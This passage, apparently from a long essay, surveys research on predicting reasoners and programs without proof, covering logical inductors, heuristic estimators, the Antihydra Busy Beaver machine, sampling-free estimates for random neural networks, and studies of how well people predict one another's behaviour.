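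Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. They also say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent that is a known program may need such beliefs to compare its options, because "this program chooses A" is a false mathematical statement if the program chooses B.

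### Successors cleverer than the agent

*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, MIRI, 2015) considers an agent reasoning about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The term "Vingean reflection" refers to this kind of reasoning and comes from the name of the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, because if it could predict the successor's every action, it would already be as clever as the successor. Similarly, a weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will beat her without knowing any of the moves the grandmaster will make.

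Fallenstein and Soares concentrated on agents that use formal proofs, which they considered the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors, published the following year, has the form they were looking for, but with probabilities. It relates a reasoner's prices on day n to its prices on a later day m, which can be 2ⁿ, for example. On day 30, the reasoner has expectations about its prices on day 1,073,741,824, which it cannot yet calculate. In the long run, it treats such later prices as more reliable than its current ones.

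However, the theorem covers only later prices from the same algorithm. The successor has run for longer and has been given more theorems, but it has the same design. A logical inductor could learn from experience that a differently built program gives good answers, as it learns other patterns. That trust would be based on a track record, which may not include the kinds of question that matter most.

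### Errors that one cannot predict

A heuristic estimator would have to judge its own reliability from the content of the arguments it receives. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π. Their first condition, iterated estimation, applies whenever Π′ is a part of Π:

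G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

An estimator that has processed only some of the arguments should expect its estimate to stay the same, on average, after it processes the rest.

One example is an estimator for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each of the 20 digits has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all 20 proofs the estimate is 78, the exact sum. After seeing only the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90.5 on average, because it can't foresee whether the second proof will raise or lower it.

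Iterated estimation allows for the engineer who expects to become certain of the opposite of the truth, since her average estimate doesn't change. A second condition, error orthogonality, excludes her. It applies when Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π:

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of any quantity X. The condition means that the two are uncorrelated by the estimator's own estimates. For the engineer, let Y be 1 if the dam is safe and 0 if it isn't, and let X = Y and Π₁ = Π. If the dam is safe, her error is 1 and her later estimate is 0, so the product is 0. If it isn't safe, her error is −1 and her later estimate is 1, so the product is −1. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is −½ instead of 0.

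Christiano and colleagues report two difficulties with these conditions. First, an estimator might satisfy them with a special rule that returns its estimate given Π′ whenever it recognises a question about its own estimate given Π. They want the conditions to follow from how the estimator handles arguments in general. Second, the conditions provide little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest case requires it to evaluate an expression that contains its own code.

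A proof checker illustrates the first difficulty. For a particular statement x and a particular purported proof of it, the claim "if the checker accepts this proof, x is true" is always provable. If the purported proof is valid, it proves x and therefore the claim; if it isn't, a record of the checker rejecting it proves the claim. A good checker should verify such a proof without a special rule. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which applies to the general claim that x is true if any proof of it exists.

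To avoid questions about an estimator's own output, Christiano and colleagues also tried requiring the errors to average out over a known range of problems. They showed that when the problem is to estimate the average product of several related random quantities, calculating a suitable linear estimate can be as hard as counting all the solutions of a complicated logical puzzle. They also considered the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. The permanent of a table of positive numbers is always positive, but the method sometimes gave negative estimates. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and left open whether any formal condition captures the idea of unpredictable errors.

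## Predicting programs and neural networks without proof

Researchers can try heuristic arguments on programs without first deciding how an ideal estimator should work. Turing's theorem rules out a method that is right about every program, but it doesn't determine how often a good method fails. A few steps of simulation are enough to predict what some programs will do, while for others a page of arithmetic gives a confident prediction even though nobody has found a proof. Such a prediction goes wrong when the program has a pattern that the arithmetic leaves out, and a designed or trained program is more likely to have one than a program picked at random.

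### Almost every program, on one kind of tape

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. Its head moves along a tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the machine is always in one of n states. Its program is a table with 2n entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, which may be a special state that halts the machine.

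Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that for almost all such programs, a quick method settles whether the machine halts, provided that the tape has a left end and the head starts there. "Almost all" means that the share of n-state programs that the method settles approaches 100% as n grows. The method runs the program for at most n steps and gives an answer only if the machine halts, or its head falls off the left end, before any state repeats.

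It succeeds so often because most programs move the head off the end of the tape within a few steps. Half do so on the first step, because the first entry they use sends the head left. The rest move right and enter another state, which is nearly always a new one if n is large. These programs have not yet used the table's entries for the new state, so half of them go left next and half go right. Until a state repeats, the head therefore moves like a walker who tosses a fair coin before each step. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walker is certain to step off the end eventually. About 69% do so within five steps, and about 99% within 6,400.

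Hamkins and Miasnikov count falling off the tape as a failure to halt, so hardly any programs halt in their model. Someone who predicted "never halts" every time would also be right about almost all of them. Their method's advantage is that it answers only when the answer is certain.

The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because the head then has nowhere to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether the theorem holds for such machines, and called this dependence on the choice of tape unsatisfactory. For any kind of tape, they could show only that at least 13.5% of programs are easy in the long run. Each of the 2n entries avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), so the share of programs that never mention it is

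(n/(n + 1))²ⁿ,

which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%. A machine with such a program obviously never halts.

*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a problem "almost decidable" if its undecidable part fits into a negligible share of the cases. But that share may contain every case that matters. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that most C++ programs would contain errors that stop them from running if we counted every possible text as a program. Likewise, nobody would install a dam controller that broke down within five steps, so the programs people use all belong to the negligible share.

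### Antihydra

Researchers in the online project bbchallenge study small Turing machines one at a time, on tapes that are infinite in both directions. They want to find BB(n), the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes when started on a blank tape. They have established that BB(5) is 47,176,870. To find BB(6), they have to understand Antihydra, a six-state machine they discovered in June 2024.

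Whether Antihydra halts depends on a list of whole numbers. The list starts with 8, and each new number is one and a half times the last, rounded down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and so on. The machine halts if the list ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Equivalently, it halts if a score that starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one ever reaches −1.

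Suppose that each number is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever came before. Let P(s) be the probability that the score ever reaches −1 if it now stands at s. Then

P(s) = ½P(s − 1) + ½P(s + 2),

and the solution, given in BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, is

P(s) = ((√5 − 1)/2)ˢ⁺¹, or about 0.618ˢ⁺¹.

| Numbers checked | Score | Estimated chance of ever halting |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 62% |
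| 7 (from 8 to 90) | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2³⁸, or about 275 billion | above 137 billion | below 2.9 × 10^−28,723,042,565 |

Although the argument at first favours halting, the score rises by half a point per number on average, and has risen at about that rate as far as anyone has checked. It can fall by only 1 at a time, so the machine cannot halt within the next 137 billion numbers. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) gives a weaker upper limit on the chance of halting, 10^−200,000,000, which a shorter simulation would support.

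These tiny figures cover only what Christiano and colleagues call chance. The list isn't random, because the starting number determines every number after it. Antihydra would halt if some pattern eventually made more than two thirds of the numbers odd for long enough, and no simulation so far would have revealed the pattern.

A proof would have to rule out every such pattern. The numbers grow like a constant times (3/2)ⁿ, and whether they are odd or even depends on fine details of the powers of 3/2. BusyBeaverWiki compares the difficulty to Mahler's Z-number problem, a long-standing open question about the fractional parts of such powers. A proof that these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 might imply that the score behaves like a random walk, but nobody has found one. In late October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki still listed Antihydra as unsolved.

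Specialists call machines of this kind "Cryptids". According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, as it stood in February 2026, probabilistic arguments pointed clearly to either halting or not halting for all but one of the known six-state Cryptids. Recent AI systems have found more Cryptids. The Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini model that found arithmetic rules for 11 previously undocumented six-state machines and proved the rules in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The system did not establish whether any of the 11 halts. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) calls such halting questions a central obstacle to finding the remaining Busy Beaver values.

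### Hard to prove or impossible to prove

Turing's theorem does not imply that we can never know whether Antihydra halts. For any single machine, one of two trivial programs gives the correct answer, the one that prints "halts" or the one that prints "never halts", and the difficulty is finding out which. Antihydra's rules also do not refer to any predictor, unlike those of Turing's D.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that many true statements have no proof even though they contain no self-reference. For example, a complicated rule f might give 0 or 1 for every whole number, with no apparent pattern or bias. If f behaves like a series of coin tosses, it is almost certain that more than 1% of its first N values are 1 for every N above 100. But a proof needs to use some structure in f, and f may have none. A similar question arises for Antihydra's score, with a third in place of 1%.

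But a long wait for a proof is weak evidence that none exists. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about how evenly the primes are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had proved it with the help of the company's model Claude. He published the proof only as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. An earlier report, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that the checker cannot confirm that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, which people have to check themselves.

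### Two searches with surprising results

How much should we trust an argument like the one about Antihydra? Christiano and colleagues discuss two older cases, which we can think of as programs. One program searches for positive whole numbers with

a³ + b³ = c³,

and halts if it finds them. For each a, there are a³ whole numbers above a³ and up to 2a³. Exactly a of these are the sum of a³ and a cube no larger than a³, and about 0.26a are perfect cubes. If the two properties are unrelated, we should expect about 0.26/a numbers to have both. Adding this up over all values of a gives a total that grows slowly without limit, so the heuristic argument predicts with probability 1 that the program halts.

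In fact there are no solutions, as Fermat's last theorem implies. The heuristic argument predicted about three solutions among numbers up to a million, with about a 5% chance of none, so finding none there was little reason to doubt it. A different kind of argument gave a stronger reason. Mathematicians found a formula that turns any solution into a larger one, then showed that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, so the probability that any exist falls from 1 to 0, even without a proof of the full theorem.

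A second program searches for solutions to

a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴.

Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but a heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spaced very far apart. A mathematician found one in 1988. The smallest is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴, so a program that checks every combination until it finds a solution does halt.

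Christiano and colleagues consider the cubes an exception and think the simple argument is usually right when it predicts only a few solutions, but they give no count of its successes and failures. Antihydra might be another exception, though nobody has found anything for it like the formula for cubes.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

In both searches, someone has to combine a first argument with later ones that may overturn it. A heuristic estimator would do this mechanically. It takes a formal description of a quantity and a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess, even if the set is empty. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that it should have:

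- The estimate of a constant is the constant itself.
- Estimates add up, so that the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- A proof that X is at least 0 has a counterpart among the heuristic arguments that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
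- If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the two separate estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six. One simple estimator that fails accepts only proofs that a quantity lies between two limits, and returns the midpoint. Let A and B be two complicated quantities that are each 0 or 1. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1 and the others are 0, so they add up to 1. But if nobody can prove anything more about A and B, the estimator gives each product ½, so its estimates add up to 2.

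Christiano and colleagues suggest starting with circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which turns two bits into one, and the task is to estimate how often the final bit is 1 when the inputs are random. They give an example with three input bits, x, y and z. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Gate c gives 1 if x and z differ.
2. Gate a gives 1 if x or y is 1, and gate b gives 1 if y or z is 1.
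3. One AND gate gives 1 if a and c are both 1. Another gives 1 if b and c are both 1.
4. The output is 1 if exactly one of the two AND gates gives 1.

The simplest estimator treats the inputs to every gate as independent. Gate c gives 1 half the time, and gates a and b do so three quarters of the time, so each AND gate gets ½ × ¾, or 3/8. The estimate for the output is then

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64,

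or about 47%. The true figure is 2/8, or 25%, because the output is 1 only if x alone or z alone is 1.

The estimates for the AND gates were correct, but the gates share an input and tend to give 1 together. Both give 1 in 2/8 of cases, compared with 9/64 if they were independent. If someone supplies that fact as an argument, the estimate becomes 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8, which is correct.

With eight possible inputs, we could just try them all. An estimator is more useful when there are many inputs and the output is almost never 1. We would need about 2²⁵⁶ random samples to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹², but we may be able to do so quickly by reasoning about the gates.

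### Valid arguments that mislead

Christiano and colleagues explain why even an ideal estimator could not guarantee that every valid argument brings its estimate closer to the truth. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. If A is actually 1 and the other two are −1, the true sum is −1. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate from 0 to 1, so the error grows from 1 to 2, even though the proof is valid and the estimator has used it correctly.

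Arguments that someone chooses on purpose can distort the estimate much more. Suppose that 50 of 100 such numbers are 1 and the other 50 are −1. The true sum is 0, and so is the first estimate. An advocate who wants a high estimate can raise it to 50 by proving only that the 50 positive numbers are positive. An opponent can bring it back to 0 by proving that the other 50 are negative, but until then the estimate is off by 50, even though every argument is sound. Christiano and colleagues say that in some cases selected arguments also prevent any reasonable estimate in a finite time.

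A proof checker does not have this weakness, because one valid proof settles a question no matter who supplied it. Anyone using a heuristic estimator to judge a program would have to consider who supplied the arguments, particularly if it was the program's maker.

### Whether every truth has an argument

Suppose mathematicians checked far enough and found that twin primes stopped appearing. The heuristic argument gives this a probability of 0. Would there have to be an argument that everyone had overlooked, or could it happen by coincidence?

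Christiano and colleagues call an estimator "sound" if no set of arguments can permanently reduce a true statement's probability to nothing. In symbols, write E(φ | A, B) for the probability of φ given a set of arguments A and further arguments B. For every true φ,

inf over A of sup over B of E(φ | A, B) > 0.

The condition is that for any arguments A against a true statement, there is a reply B that brings the statement's estimated probability back above some fixed level. An estimator can meet this condition in uninteresting ways, such as always accepting the longest argument. The condition is interesting only for an estimator that reasons from the structure of a problem, as a proof does, rather than just counting examples.

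Christiano and colleagues cite the history of mathematics as evidence that such an estimator may be possible. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. Decades later, mathematicians found a heuristic explanation. Primes and their powers, taken together, should split evenly between the two remainders. But the square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so more of the primes themselves must leave 3. The argument relies on a generalised version of Riemann's hypothesis, which was well supported but unproved in 2022. Alpöge says his method also proves this version. Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities of this kind now have an explanation. That belief rests on their own judgement of what counts as an explanation, since nobody has a formal definition.

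Self-reference also limits what a heuristic estimator can predict, though only mildly. A diagonal argument shows that at least one true statement has no arguments that raise its probability to 100% and keep it there. Let G be the sentence "no arguments permanently raise G to 100%". If G is true, it is a true statement with no such arguments. If G is false, some arguments make the estimator permanently certain of G, so none can make it permanently certain of the true statement "G is false".

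They found no similar argument against soundness. Given a self-referential sentence, an estimator might keep changing its estimate forever as new arguments arrive, or it might settle slightly below 100%, with the gap reflecting uncertainty about its own soundness. The definition allows both behaviours.

Löb's theorem does not seem to apply here either, for much the same reason as with Christiano's agent that treats its own judgement as evidence. If an estimator trusted itself, learning that a strong argument for X exists would raise its probability for X before anyone produced the argument, but later arguments could still lower that probability.

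An estimator of this kind might even become confident that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but it can prove that each finite selection of its axioms has a consistency proof. An estimator that treated the existence of a proof as persuasive could accept that every such selection is consistent. Any contradiction in ZFC would use only finitely many axioms, so the estimator could then conclude that ZFC is almost certainly consistent. Christiano and colleagues describe this part of their paper as speculation, since nobody has built an estimator on which to test it.

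### Averages without samples in random networks

Their own best attempt at an estimator for circuits sometimes gave probabilities below 0 or above 1, but a related method has since worked well on a simple type of neural network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons. In a network of width n, each hidden layer takes n numbers, forms n weighted sums of them and, in the standard version, replaces every negative sum with 0. Wu and colleagues choose the weights at random, then estimate that particular network's average output when its inputs are random numbers from a bell curve.

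The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. Wu and colleagues instead calculate how each layer changes the distribution of the numbers passing through it. For example, if a weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, replacing the negative values with 0 raises its mean to about 0.40. They can do this for every sum in a layer, then use the results to calculate the next layer, without running the network on any inputs.

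As in the circuit, relationships between the numbers matter. Suppose the next layer adds two numbers, each from such a bell curve, and replaces a negative total with 0. The result averages 0.56 if the two numbers are independent and 0.80 if they are always equal. The method therefore tracks cumulants, a series of quantities that starts with the means, followed by the variances and covariances. Higher cumulants measure how far the numbers depart from a joint bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more time but usually gives a better estimate, and the method treats the ones it leaves out as zero.

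Wu and colleagues compared this with sampling on networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers, the better versions of their method had a squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. The advantage was about 1,000 times with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. Their method spent most of its running time on minor operations that this comparison hardly counts, so its advantage in actual time depends on better software.

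Wu and colleagues also proved a theorem about very wide networks. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error ε, their method reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so their method is faster by a factor of about n at large widths. The theorem covers networks that apply polynomials to their weighted sums. It does not strictly cover the networks in the main experiments, which replace negative numbers with 0, because that operation is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues expect that the theorem could be extended to those networks.

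The method did especially well with rare events. In one test, it estimated the probability that a number in the last layer would exceed a high threshold. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic allowed 5,695 runs, which would usually miss a one-in-a-million event and give an estimate of 0. For probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, the new method had a typical error of less than 30%. It outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. An agent's most dangerous actions may be this rare, so a method that works only on common events could miss them.

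### From random to trained networks

The theorem about wide networks resembles Hamkins and Miasnikov's result, because both describe the average behaviour of randomly chosen programs. Training selects a network's weights for their combined effect, so the weights may become related in ways that the method ignores. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. It learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, and they suspect that their method became less accurate as the weights stopped being random. The method also does poorly on narrow networks, and its error, unlike that of sampling, grows with the number of layers.

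Wu and colleagues suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a remainder that behaves randomly. Finding the structured part would probably require a record of the training. They conjecture that, given such a record, reasoning about a network's workings can always match sampling. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They call the conjecture bold, and their results so far cover only random networks.

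Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton reported in 2025 that they could estimate the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models better than by plain sampling. Their best method searched for inputs that lead to the rare output, so it still ran the model many times. Extrapolating from the model's internal numbers worked less well.

Formal proofs about trained networks are possible, but they take a lot of computation or a detailed understanding of the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that they had trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The most direct proof tries every input. A network that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and each further number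 multiplies this by 64. A shorter proof must use knowledge of how the network works to cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks and found that a more accurate understanding of a network led to tighter bounds. They identified the build-up of small, patternless errors as a major obstacle to proofs about larger networks.

Such errors add up to more in a proof than in a heuristic argument. Suppose a calculation leaves out 256 small effects, each either 0.01 or −0.01. A proof must allow for all of them having the same sign, so the total error could be as large as 2.56. If a heuristic argument treats the signs as independent, the effects should mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.16. This smaller figure is much more useful if the signs really are unrelated. But if training has given the effects the same sign, the error can be 2.56,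 which only the proof allows for.

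## How well people predict other people

Jacob Steinhardt's 2013 argument depended on the premise that people reason at least somewhat reliably about one another. He gave no evidence for this, though everyday experience, such as driving on a busy road, may seem to support it. Researchers have found that the accuracy of such predictions ranges from nearly perfect to barely better than chance. It depends heavily on whether the prediction is about a routine, a single act, the average of a group or the course of a life.

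In most of these studies, the people being predicted never saw the forecasts, so they couldn't act against them as Clara does. When the forecasts failed, the usual causes were missing information, chance events and poor judgement, not a diagonal argument.

### Beliefs, simulation and base rates

The most familiar way to predict people is to work out what they want and believe, then assume they will act accordingly. If a colleague wants coffee and thinks the café opens at eight, she will probably be there at eight, even if it opens at nine. Children take some years to learn to allow for false beliefs like hers. In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy who leaves his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. When asked where the boy would look for it, none of the children aged three to four consistently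 chose the first cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

Another way to predict what someone will do is to imagine being in their position and see what one would decide. In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman argued that much everyday prediction works like this. The predictor doesn't need a theory of how minds work, but her mind must be similar to the other person's, and she has to set aside anything that only she knows. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Newton, people tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs and estimated how often a listener would recognise them. They expected a success rate of 50%, but the listeners named only 3 songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and did not allow enough for the listeners being unable to hear it.

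A predictor can also ignore what people are thinking and use a base rate, which is how often people in the same position act in a given way. A landlord who knows that 95 in 100 tenants pay on time can expect the next tenant to do so without knowing anything about her character.

### Routine and convention

Much of an ordinary day is easy to forecast. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) studied three months of mobile phone records from 50,000 people and found that a person was at their most usual place for a given hour of the week about 70% of the time. From the regularity of people's movements, they calculated that an ideal method could predict a typical person's location correctly about 93% of the time.

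Conventions make even strangers predictable. Drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect everyone else to, so the expectation is a fixed point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. His sample was small and informal, but people choosing at random would hardly ever have met.

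Researchers seldom study such easy predictions, because confirming that diners pay their bills would add nothing to what is already known. Published studies therefore make people look less predictable than they are. Steinhardt's premise is most likely to hold for behaviour that follows routine or convention, but neither helps much in predicting a newly built mind, which has no routines yet.

### The course of a life

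*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that used data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. The 160 teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams built their models using the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers tested the models on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

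The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the entry) / (squared errors from always predicting the average).

A perfect entry scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average for everybody scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. Even with a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from always predicting the average.

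Complex models predicted only slightly better than a simple one that used four pieces of information. Three were about the mother when the child was born: her race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome at age nine, or something closely related to it. This model was only slightly worse than the best entry and beat many of the others. The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the truth, and they tended to be wrong about the same families.

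A poor forecaster can have high accuracy when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives an eviction rate of 6% for the families used to build the models. Predicting "no eviction" for all of them would have been right 94% of the time but would have missed every eviction.

To find out why the forecasts were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They divide the expected squared error into two parts. Let Y be a child's grade average, X everything on record about the child, and f(X) the forecast. Then

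E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

The variance term measures how much grades differ among children who look identical in the data, so a better method cannot reduce it. The remaining term measures how far the forecast is from those children's average grade. A statistical forecast of a life is therefore a kind of base rate, even when it uses thousands of facts.

The interviews gave examples of what the data left out. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy called Charles, who reported 1.75. That term he attended an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour used to get her ready for school when her mother was in difficulties. A survey could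 have asked about that, but Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have improved the predictions much overall.

Collecting more information also makes learning harder. Even if all 12,942 facts were yes-or-no answers, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model can't learn the average outcome for each combination directly, because most of them will never appear in its data.

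Salganik and colleagues warn that predictability may differ for other outcomes, periods and kinds of data. For example, *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to make predictions that were nearly as accurate as, or more accurate than, those based on genetic data or expert assessment.

### Lies and obedience

Lie detection means judging whether a person believes what they are saying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

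The judges' experience made no difference. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports on another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which the best individual scores were about 75%, no higher than the luckiest guessers would have got.

A liar resembles a contrary agent more than anyone in the Fragile Families data does, because she is trying to mislead the judge. She can do this without knowing the judge's verdict in advance, by behaving as an honest person would.

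People judge statements more accurately in daily life than in experiments if most of what they hear is true. If only 1 statement in 10 were a lie, judges who recognised truths and lies at the same rates as in the experiments would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. Experimenters nearly always use equal numbers of truths and lies, so *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this difference in mind.

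The best-known failure to predict how people will act comes from Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Milgram told 40 men to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks for a supposed experiment on learning. The shocks were fake and the other person was an actor. Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) continued to the highest of the 30 levels. According to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*, Yale psychology students had predicted that only 1.2% would.

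*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% gave the maximum shock. This is far above what the students predicted, but it shows that 65% is not a general rate of obedience. The rate depended on details such as how close the participant was to the victim and to the experimenter.

Later researchers have questioned whether the men believed they were hurting anyone. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed the shocks were painful gave weaker ones, on average, than those who had doubts. PsyPost (2019) describes an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded just after the experiments, in which most of the obedient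 participants said they had continued because they didn't believe the victim was being harmed.

Participants who said they didn't believe the pain was real may have been making excuses, and other researchers object that disbelief cannot easily explain the results of the many replications. But if the participants were sincere, part of the students' mistake was overestimating how convincing the experiment would be. The students may have expected people to refuse to hurt someone, and may have been right about many of those who thought the pain was real.

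Knowing the base rate seems to help people predict others. Grzyb and Dolinski (2017), in *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm*, asked people when an average participant would stop obeying. Those who already knew Milgram's results predicted a later stopping point than those who didn't, but they were no less optimistic about themselves.

### Experts and averages

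The average behaviour of a large group should be easier to predict than a single person's, because individual differences partly cancel out. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested this with an experiment in which people scored points by alternately pressing two keys for ten minutes. More than 200 academic experts saw the average scores for three rates of pay, then predicted the averages under 15 other conditions, such as payment after a delay or to a charity. The average of their forecasts was close to the results, and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank were no more accurate than the rest.

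Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the same forecasts with a straight-line rule. The rule estimated the effect of pay from the three known scores and assumed that nothing else, such as a delay, mattered. Individual economists did no better than the rule, and both had a typical error of about 223 points. For comparison, the average score was 2,029 among participants paid one cent per 100 points.

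The two findings are compatible, because for any group of forecasters

average squared error = squared error of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts.

Suppose the true score is 2,000 and two economists predict 1,900 and 2,200. Their errors are 100 and 200, but the average of their forecasts is 2,050, which is off by only 50.

Averaging predictions doesn't help when everyone errs in the same direction. Bowen found a shared bias in four other studies, in which behavioural scientists overestimated how well their field's methods and findings would hold up.

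| What they predicted | Forecasters | Average forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits a week, from 53 kinds of encouragement | 90 practitioners | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people, from 22 kinds of text message | 24 academics | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Increase in a desired behaviour in trials by US government "nudge units", in percentage points | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 | 1.61 |
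| Chance that a published psychology finding would replicate | 76 psychologists | 54% | 32% |

In the first three rows, predicting no effect would have been more accurate than the typical expert's prediction. In the last row, the psychologists had a Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every study a 50% chance. Bowen points out that scientists tend to study questions without obvious answers, so these tasks were probably harder than most.

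### Guessing what others will guess

None of these experts had to consider what the participants expected them to predict, but players in a game often have to predict one another's predictions.

In 1995 the economist Rosemarie Nagel published *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, an experiment in which groups of students each chose a number from 0 to 100. The winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked this out, the best guess is about 22. In general, a player who takes k steps guesses

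50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

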